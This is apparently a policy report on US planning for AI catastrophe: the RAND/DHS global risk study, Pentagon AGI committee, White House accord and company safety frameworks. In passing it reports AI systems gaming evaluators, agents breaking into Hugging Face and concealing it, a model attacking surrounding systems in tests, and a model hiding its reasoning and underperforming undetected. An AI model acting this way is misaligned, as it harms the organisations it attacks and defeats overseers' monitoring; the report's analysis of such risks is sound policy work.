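The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the study from a research centre that RAND runs for it. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed published research on all six threats, treating AI and synthetic biology as the emerging technologies. They searched databases in September 2023 for work published since 2013. One search returned 625 papers, of which 251 matched the search terms for climate change, 88 for AI and 16 for supervolcanoes.

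They looked at four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. They reasoned that a disaster could kill relatively few people and still stop society from functioning. They also counted slow harms, such as those that might build up as AI takes over more critical infrastructure. The British government, by contrast, keeps chronic risks out of its main register.

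| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence | Trend over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
| Severe pandemic | No overall figure | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for engineered ones and laboratory accidents | Increasing |
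| Severe climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades | Increasing |
| Asteroid or comet impact | About once in 10 million years for global devastation | Geological record and astronomical observation | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions happen, limited on when and where | Constant |

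The trend for AI is less certain than it appears in the table. Willis and colleagues expected the risk to grow as AI became more capable and widely used, but wrote that the uncertainties made the change hard to determine with any confidence.

They chose not to make probabilities their main result. For new or poorly understood hazards, they would have had little confidence in any estimate, even one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought that comparing such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. Instead, they described how each hazard could lead to catastrophe and where people might intervene.

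This was a reasonable choice, but it left one of the law's requirements unmet. Congress allowed for some individual threats being impossible to estimate, but made no such exception for the combined 30-year risk, and Willis and colleagues gave no combined figure. A 30-year figure is easy to calculate for the natural hazards. At one supervolcanic eruption every 15,000 years, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 0.2%. For an asteroid large enough to devastate the planet, it is about 3 in a million. But the total would depend almost entirely on nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI, for which the evidence is worst.

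### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, because software, unlike an asteroid, can do physical damage only through people, machines or weapons. They wrote that people could deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe, or that an AI system with influence over something critical could pursue the wrong goal or malfunction.

Nuclear war is their clearest example. They thought the least likely cause was a badly designed system launching a weapon by itself. They considered it much more likely that software would wrongly report an incoming attack and a person would order retaliation. A government might also start a war because it overestimated AI's ability to find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles in a first strike.

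To explain how AI could pursue the wrong goal, they cited an experiment in which researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grab. They also warned that punishing an AI system for lying might teach it to lie better, since its trainers can only punish the lies they detect.

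This approach lets existing agencies take on much of the work. Officials who already deal with nuclear weapons can examine AI in warning systems, and health officials can examine its use in designing pathogens. But the approach also makes the risk from AI harder to see. Suppose the chance of nuclear war in the next 30 years is 5% without AI and 7% with it. The extra two percentage points are due to AI, but a list of separate hazards would probably put them under nuclear war. An official who read only the entry for AI would underestimate the benefit of making AI safer.

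The approach is also poorly suited to assessing loss of control. Willis and colleagues discussed AI takeover separately, and when they compared all the hazards, they placed AGI with the wrong goals among the threats with global consequences and weak evidence. They thought the likelihood of a takeover over a period such as 100 years was unknowable, and found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen in the next 30. They wrote that even if people lost control of a very capable system, it was unclear how a catastrophe would follow. They called such scenarios thought exercises rather than evidence-based concerns.

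A lack of compelling evidence that something could happen is not evidence that it won't. Willis and colleagues had just said that little evidence or modelling existed, so they were unlikely to have found much support for either view. A busy official could easily read the sentence as a forecast that the country was safe until the 2050s.

### What has overtaken the findings on AI

Some of this was out of date within two years. Willis and colleagues described existing AI as "narrow", or limited to a single area. That description already fit poorly with the language models discussed in the same chapter, and it fits even less well now.

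The claim that fears about control had no empirical basis has lost the most credibility, because AI agents broke into Hugging Face. In September 2026, Sanger and Volz reported in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that more than 1,300 computer scientists had since called for the industry to slow down.

The break-in was far from a global catastrophe, and it doesn't show how likely a takeover is. But AI agents did get out, coordinate and conceal what they had done, which are three of the steps in most accounts of how people might lose control. The study suggests a possible later step in its passage on power grids and water treatment, which warns of serious disruption if an attacker compromises the AI that runs them. In 2024 the obvious attacker was a person, but an AI agent could now do at least some of the hacking.

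The argument that AI amplifies existing risks has lasted better. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (August 2026) argued that AI changes their speed, scale and interaction, and doesn't simply add a new category. The Federation's earlier briefing for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (May 2026), likewise described AI as worsening cyber, biological and nuclear dangers.

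Willis and colleagues also decided that response and recovery were "not applicable" to AI, because there were too many undefined ways for a catastrophe to unfold. AI was the only one of the six hazards for which they listed no way to respond or limit the damage. For supervolcanoes, they included the untested idea of containing erupted material with tents in the stratosphere. Their reasoning on AI is hard to accept, because the law's strategy is meant to work whatever the cause.

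### What happened next

RAND announced the study on 31 October 2024, ten months after the report to Congress was due. RAND wrote it to inform FEMA's response to the law, and its findings don't necessarily reflect the department's views. But the policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr. treated it as the department's own assessment and welcomed it as a starting point (Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*).

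| Duty | Deadline | Publicly known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress | 23 December 2023, then every ten years | RAND's supporting study |
| Strategy for civilians | None | None apparent |
| Exercise to test the strategy | One year after the strategy joins the plans | None apparent |
| Report on the exercise | One year after the exercise | None apparent |

Congress set no date for the strategy, and the later deadlines depend on it, so the department could leave the strategy unwritten indefinitely without missing a deadline for the exercise. The department may have done some of the work privately, and FEMA has national plans for several specific emergencies, including power outages and biological and nuclear incidents. These plans would help with some of the effects of an AI disaster, but each covers one kind of emergency and can't replace a strategy that assumes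 several systems have failed at once.

There is little sign that the present administration has continued the work. In *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents*, the Congressional Research Service noted that the administration and some members of Congress were reviewing FEMA's role, and considered whether the agency could still coordinate the response to major incidents. An agency under review is unlikely to volunteer for a task that has no deadline and concerns the end of civilisation. Sanger and Volz report that when Trump was asked in September 2026 whether he was concerned that AI could lead to human extinction, he said he wasn't, and that his concern was failing to "win AI". The work could resume in a Homeland Security programme, described by the OECD, that identifies emerging risks across the department.

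The next report is due in December 2033. By then, the searches behind RAND's study will be more than ten years old. A ten-year cycle is far too slow for AI, though it suits supervolcanoes, whose probability hardly changes.

### Did the duty to look ahead change anything?

Supporters of the law can point to the study itself. FEMA mostly deals with hurricanes, floods and fires, and would have had little reason to help commission a chapter on AI that deceives its trainers if the law had not mentioned emerging technologies. The law also made human extinction an ordinary subject for civil servants, who can now cite a statute if colleagues dismiss it as science fiction. Its 30-year period is also long enough to include dangers that the UK's five-year horizon can leave out.

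It is harder to show that the study influenced decisions. A few months after its release, an expert panel assessed 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, and the findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. When Congress became alarmed in September 2026, Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* attributed much of the urgency to a departing Anthropic researcher's public warning. Lawmakers proposed a new regulator, a special session and mandatory testing of models. A Senate subcommittee on disaster management began investigating the Hugging Face break-in and would be well placed to ask what had happened to the strategy for civilians.

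The main criticism of the law is that it makes nobody responsible for reducing the risks it describes. Two officials are responsible for the assessment, but the law gives the Secretary no new authority beyond coordinating assessments and reports, and it provides no money for acting on the results. The original Senate bill, U.S. Congress' *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), would have set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk, but the final law left the committee out. A committee might not have achieved much either, but its members would have had a reason to keep asking for the strategy.

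The critics have the better case so far, because the law has produced a serious study but, as far as the public record shows, no plan. Congress could easily fix part of the problem by setting a fixed reporting date for the civilian strategy, as it did for the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI. It could also require an update on AI every year or two while keeping the ten-year schedule for volcanoes.

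## US federal planning for AGI since 2025

Two federal assessments of advanced AI are due in early 2027. Congress ordered one from a committee of senior Pentagon officials, who must specifically consider AGI. President Trump ordered the other from a White House task force on AI in general. There is no public sign that the Pentagon committee has met. Meanwhile, the administration relies mostly on AI companies to check their own models under a voluntary accord of September 2026.

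### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan made the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, responsible for evaluating frontier models. The office was to work with developers and other agencies to test whether models could help people carry out cyber attacks or build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The plan set no capability thresholds for these abilities, so it doesn't say what the government would do if a model had one of them.

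In December 2024, a House task force led by a Republican and a Democrat recommended more evaluation of AI, according to a background paper by the House Science Committee (2026).

The White House's AI Action Plan does not discuss AGI or superintelligence. *‘AI Action Plan’ Does Not Address AGI, Superintelligence, or Alternate Intelligence* (2025), a commentary published in Insurance Journal eight days after the plan, criticised this omission. The White House conceded in the plan that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. The commentary argued that this problem will get worse as companies approach AGI, and that the government must pay for research on it because companies profit more from building more capable systems.

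The White House proposed a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, on the grounds that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It therefore treated unpredictability mainly as an obstacle to using AI, whereas someone planning for loss of control would treat it as a danger in itself.

The plan's omission of AGI is defensible because, as the British government has argued, officials can test for dangerous abilities without defining AGI. But the plan also did not list loss of control among the national security risks to test for.

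Evaluation also became a lower priority. In January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, reduced the plan to three priorities, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology.

The administration returned to evaluation in June, after Anthropic's Mythos showed how well a model could find security flaws. Rep. Andy Ogles told a House hearing that on 2 June Trump ordered three departments to develop a classified way to measure AI's cyber abilities and to design a voluntary scheme for early access to frontier models (transcribed in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Developers can give the government up to 30 days with a model before public release. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported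 that a security memorandum issued that month also directed agencies to set up a programme by October to test models jointly with the companies.

Thirty days may be enough to find a model's most obvious dangerous abilities. But the period is tied to public release, so the scheme offers little help with a model that a company uses only internally.

### The Pentagon's committee on advanced AI

Congress has dealt with AGI more directly. Section 1535 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to establish an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Its co-chairs are the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who is the second most senior military officer. Other members include the deputy heads of the armed services, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, and the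 under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget.

The full text, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), gives the committee six tasks:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including systems that approach or achieve AGI
- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, over several time horizons
- assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI
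- analyse how advanced AI in military networks would affect future commanders
- develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing such AI, with measurable goals and estimates of the money, staff and infrastructure it would need
- analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences

The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027.

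The provision closely follows *Senate Bill 2604*, which Republican Senator Mike Rounds introduced in July 2025. Congress kept the bill's dates, co-chairs and most of its membership, but changed its subject.

| | Senate bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | Advanced AI, including AGI |
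| Definition of AGI | Systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | Also technical guardrails, and ways for people to override AI |
| Resources | May include purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | No special funding methods |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least every three months |

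The law defines "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, as Kraus (2026) also pointed out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The Senate's definition had problems, since "match or exceed" covers superintelligence as well as AGI, and a system with the "potential" to match people might not yet do so. Still, it would have given the committee a starting point. Without a definition, members could spend several of their few meetings deciding what they are supposed to assess.

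The broader subject partly makes up for this. The committee has to plan for AI more advanced than today's whether or not anyone calls it AGI, so disagreement over the term need not stop its work. The enacted law also improves on the Senate bill by adding language on human control. The Senate bill treated AGI mainly as something for the Pentagon to acquire or for an enemy to use, while the enacted law also allows for the possibility that American commanders might need to override their own system.

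It is unclear whether the committee exists. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public material by 30 June showing that the Pentagon had formed it or that it had met. They noted that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce either, so both may have happened without public notice. No announcement appears to have followed by early December.

In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for a staff briefing for the committee on the plans within 60 days. According to Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026), he also wanted the Defense Department to study China's security practices and what sabotage of frontier models might look like.

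Even a committee formed on time would probably meet only three or four times before its report was due. Congress gave it no staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues worry that its busy members will send subordinates, who might produce a report that satisfies the law but leaves the difficult disagreements for later. They suggest that Congress press the committee to spend the 11 months between its report and its end date putting its findings into practice.

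Section 1533 of the same act creates a second Pentagon team, which must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and use it on the department's major systems by 1 January 2028, the day after the committee's mandate ends. This requirement applies to systems with at least 500 users a year, excluding those used only for research or testing. The department's most capable model could therefore go unassessed if it were experimental or had few users.

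The Pentagon's strategy may also work against the committee. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, described the military's adoption of AI as "a race". Kraus quotes another line from the strategy, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That could be a responsible position on software that sorts maintenance records, but an imperfectly aligned AGI with access to military networks could act against its commanders, and Congress asked the committee to weigh that kind of risk.

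### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page accord on frontier AI. The accord commits each company to four layers of checks, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies and administration officials agreed on the dates below, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

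| Layer | What each company promised | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Form by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
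| Board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and oversee repairs | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The first layer applies during training as well as after release, so it covers unreleased models, which the June early-access scheme may not cover.

The audits are weaker than they sound because an auditor has to establish whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. If a company has staff review 1% of what its AI agents do, an auditor could confirm this and approve the control, even if catching a dangerous agent would require reviewing 20%. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the signatories have no common auditor or testing method, so a good result at one company may not mean the same as a good result at another.

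The companies must hire auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion", according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

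The signatories agreed that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law over time. For planners, the accord's largest gap is that the auditors report to the company's board and aren't required to tell the government what they found.

### The "Super Intelligence Force"

Trump announced his AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, leads it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Hegseth are members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and the investor David Sacks, Clayton's predecessor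 as the president's AI adviser, are outside participants.

Under its reported charter, the task force must examine risks to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, along with biological threats. Its report to Trump must also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Another item, which could matter a great deal for planning, is whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards.

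None of the task force's reported topics is AGI. The closest topic is in a separate study that the task force commissioned from the president's council of science advisers. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the study's three areas as cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third area could include loss of control, or it could cover little more than legal liability.

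The task force has 120 days to report. Gold reports that this period began when the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which makes the report due on about 12 February 2027. Counting from Trump's announcement would make it due on 1 February. The Pentagon committee's report and the companies' minimum standards are both due on 31 January, so the task force would have less than two weeks to take account of either.

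The two reports should be easy to coordinate, because Michael's Pentagon post gives him a seat on the steering committee by law and he is also a vice chair of the task force. The public may see only the Pentagon's report, since Congress told the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part. The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has no known duty to publish anything.

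The task force's practical work may prove more useful than its report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. The task force's first incident involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

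A working reporting system would give the government its first regular record of AI incidents, which officials lack when they estimate risk. It would also help the United States do its part in the incident channel with China. However, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that reported late. Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained to CNN that the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

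### Racing, existing law and verification

Administration officials mostly argue that the worst outcome is for a rival to develop the technology first. In remarks quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force AI task force*, Clayton said that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, particularly from adversaries, while coming first would put the country in a better position to deal with them. Kupor added that there is "no magical kill switch", because other countries would carry on if the United States slowed down. In September the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, called AI a race the country cannot lose, according to the Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*.

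Mythos is good evidence for this view. Because an American company built it first, about 50 large companies could use it to find and fix flaws in their software before an enemy had anything similar. If a hostile state had built it first, it could have used the same flaws to break in.

But a lead protects a country only from its rivals. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American company, and a larger lead over China would not have stopped them. A lead is valuable partly because it gives a country time to be careful. A country with a 12-month lead could spend three months on testing and still be nine months ahead. Clayton's argument therefore supports testing as long as the lead is comfortable, and Trump told executives in September that the lead was "very big".

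In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), Jim Mitre, a former Pentagon official, warned that an American crash programme to build AGI might spur China to race and make the world less stable. He also warned that a moratorium might let China or another country pull ahead and perhaps turn the technology into a weapon. He advised against a strategy that deals with only one of these problems.

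Some officials think existing law is largely sufficient. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Kupor pointed to laws on product liability and corporate responsibility, and said that companies should take those laws seriously if they believe they are releasing something they can't control. The advantages of these laws are that they already apply, don't need a definition of AGI, and don't go out of date when a new model appears. The Justice Department has also created a task force to coordinate its AI cases. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes it as aimed at foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters.

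Liability works well for ordinary accidents but poorly for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion releases a model with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it has a financial reason to account for only a fifth of that damage. Courts also act after the harm is done, and prosecutors may have no one to charge if an AI system causes damage that nobody intended.

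Clayton has suggested finance as a model, because regulators and banks jointly developed ways to measure risk. The comparison is promising, but it supports new law more than he may want. Bank examiners have legal power to inspect a bank's books and order changes, and bankers know this when they negotiate with them. No federal examiner has similar powers over AI companies.

The opposing view is that a government cannot plan if it depends on companies' assurances. To prepare for an emergency, officials need to know what the strongest models can do, where they are running and what has already gone wrong, and companies hold nearly all of this information. Companies also have reasons to delay bad news, such as their share price or a coming release. Britain has already faced this problem, since Anthropic reportedly withheld its latest model from the AI Security Institute.

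Even the task force accepts part of this. Kupor said the government was not "just going to sit around and wait" for companies to say they had done their work, and he wanted officials to be able to verify what auditors found. Mitre also thought the government needed its own understanding of the technology to avoid being surprised.

In the companies' favour, Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did disclose incidents in which their agents got into other organisations' systems. Officials also can't verify much without skilled staff, who are expensive. But voluntary disclosure reveals only what a company has noticed and chosen to share, so a month without disclosures could mean that nothing happened or that nobody reported it.

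The case for verification is the strongest of these for planning purposes, partly because accepting it doesn't require rejecting the others. A government that wanted to win the race and was content with its existing laws would still need to know what its own companies had built. A duty to report serious incidents would be inexpensive and hardly slow companies down.

### Bills in Congress

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the bill that deals most directly with the risk of superintelligence. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them, and would have the department propose permanent rules to Congress. It does not appear to have reached a vote in the full Senate.

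The Sanders and Casar bills would go further by pausing work on very large models. In September the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, called on Congress to pass an AI law immediately, with a new review procedure and a role for human judgement in autonomous systems' decisions. None of these proposals had become law by early December.

A more modest proposal, an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would give the Pentagon's chief AI officer a lasting duty to prepare the department for the national security implications of AGI. Unlike the steering committee's work, this would be done by a permanent office with its own staff. The amendment's best chance of becoming law is in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2027, which Congress had not finished by early December.

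Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The Pentagon committee's report is due four weeks later, so it will go to the new Congress.

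## The safety frameworks of AI companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that describes which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company would do if a model had them. Governments depend on these frameworks because the companies know most about the strongest models and run most of the tests. In September 2026 OpenAI released the first model it had rated "Critical", its highest level, for cyberattack. OpenAI slowed development and added safeguards before the release, but the company itself decided what the rating required.

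### How an if-then commitment works

An if-then commitment starts with a threat model, an account of how a harm would come about. In one threat model in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a person with basic technical training uses AI to make a known biological or chemical weapon. An AI model would cross the capability threshold if it could give that person meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer.

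Staff then evaluate the model with automated tests and, where necessary, slower studies by outside experts. Staff test a version that rarely refuses requests, since an attacker might find a way around the refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because someone with better tools may later be able to do more with the same model.

If the model crosses the threshold, OpenAI must tighten security and add protections against misuse before releasing it. An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are good enough and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or their appointee then decides. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

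Companies can apply these frameworks without forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive, but they still have to judge how likely a release is to cause harm. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but it doesn't specify how small the remaining risk must be. If a release carried a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion disaster, the expected loss would be $500 million, and OpenAI's framework doesn't specify whether that is acceptable.

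The commitments were also meant to change how companies behave before a model becomes dangerous. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped devise the idea in 2023, describes the first goal as getting developers to work urgently on safeguards. A company that has promised not to train a certain kind of model without better security has a commercial reason to improve it.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the policies of 12 companies and found that only eight included conditions for halting development.

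### The three frameworks compared

The thresholds for Anthropic and Google DeepMind in this table come from version 3.0 of each framework.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version | 2 (April 2025) | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3.1 (April 2026) |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, AI that improves itself | Biological and chemical weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
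| Cyberattack | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: does this with new methods against hardened targets, given only a goal | No formal threshold | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | High: as useful as a good mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automates the research | Fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large, top-tier research teams | Fully automates the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |
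| What follows | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Published reports on the risks and safeguards, and a delay in some circumstances | A written argument that release is safe, and tighter security |

OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research can each be met in more than one way. A model also reaches High for cyberattacks if it automates the discovery and use of important security flaws, and Critical if it can do this without human help for flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems. AI research reaches Critical if OpenAI has an AI agent that is better than human research scientists. It also reaches Critical if, for several months, AI produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time a generation took in 2024, for example in four weeks.

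OpenAI's 2025 revision made AI self-improvement a separate category and required safeguards against misaligned models as well as malicious users. It also loosened the framework in several ways. OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it did not fit the definition of severe harm, and moved nuclear weapons to a lower tier for further research, which also includes AI that copies itself and resists shutdown. A separate document that OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties does cover loss of control. The revision also prioritised continuous testing of safeguards over safety drills, which was an unfortunate choice given what happened in 2026.

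Another clause in the 2025 revision lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI may do this only if it announces the change, the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. The conditions are sensible, but two companies with the same clause could still lower their standards in turn, each staying slightly above the other's previous level.

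Anthropic went further in this direction. Its first policy, in 2023, promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic would still delay a dangerous model if it had a clear lead, but it made no general promise to stop while rivals continued. It may seldom have such a lead, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

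In exchange, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a public roadmap of safety work, regular risk reports and external review of those reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, welcomed the roadmap and reports but noted that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. GovAI thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

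GovAI is probably right about honesty, but the old promise to stop at a known point was more useful to governments, because officials could plan around it. They can do little with a roadmap.

Google DeepMind's latest changes mostly tightened its framework. Google DeepMind (2025) had already extended its safety reviews beyond public releases to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added "tracked capability levels" to the existing critical ones in some areas. An analysis titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considered these levels and a stronger security standard real improvements, but found the new section on governance thin. The company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

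### The "Critical" rating in practice

In February 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for cyberattack capability, the first of its models to get that rating. Critics said that OpenAI's safety framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. OpenAI replied that these were required only if the model could also work alone for long periods. The critics had the better reading, since OpenAI's list of required safeguards includes the misalignment safeguards without any condition. The condition OpenAI cited appears only in the accompanying description of the risk.

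The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quoted several specialists who thought the models involved had reached Critical. Tyler Johnson, who runs the watchdog Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported this but acknowledged some room for dispute. One of the two tests requires a model to exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this attack were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer directly, but said it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers.

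If experts see a model attack a real company and still cannot agree on whether it crossed a threshold, the threshold has partly failed. The attack seems closer to the second test, in which a model carries out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. But OpenAI never publicly rated either model involved as Critical.

OpenAI gave that rating to a different model, Astra. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached the threshold, and it then announced that it could not rule this out. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the rating. Astra had scored 100% on a test of its ability to exploit known security flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6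 Sol, and found two unknown flaws in the process. Experts also confirmed that Astra could defeat a well-protected browser and operating system.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. It had delayed parts of the model's development, isolated its training systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the monitoring alone uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. The framework was probably part of the reason OpenAI took these expensive precautions.

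It is less clear whether OpenAI kept its promise to "halt further development". It never stopped all work on Astra, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it had publicly confirmed the rating. But it had promised to halt only until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and it can say it had done so. This is hard for outsiders to judge because the 2025 framework sets out detailed safeguards only for High. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but does not appear to have published a new version in time. It therefore wrote the standard for Critical models while deciding whether Astra met it.

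The evidence that the safeguards work is mixed. In tests with prompts designed to get around its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a big improvement, but refusals alone are not enough because an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also has other filters and can block accounts.

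OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when given a very hard task, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident had. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests, with its normal safeguards off, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal wrongdoing there. When testers told it to underperform on an evaluation, it did so undetected.

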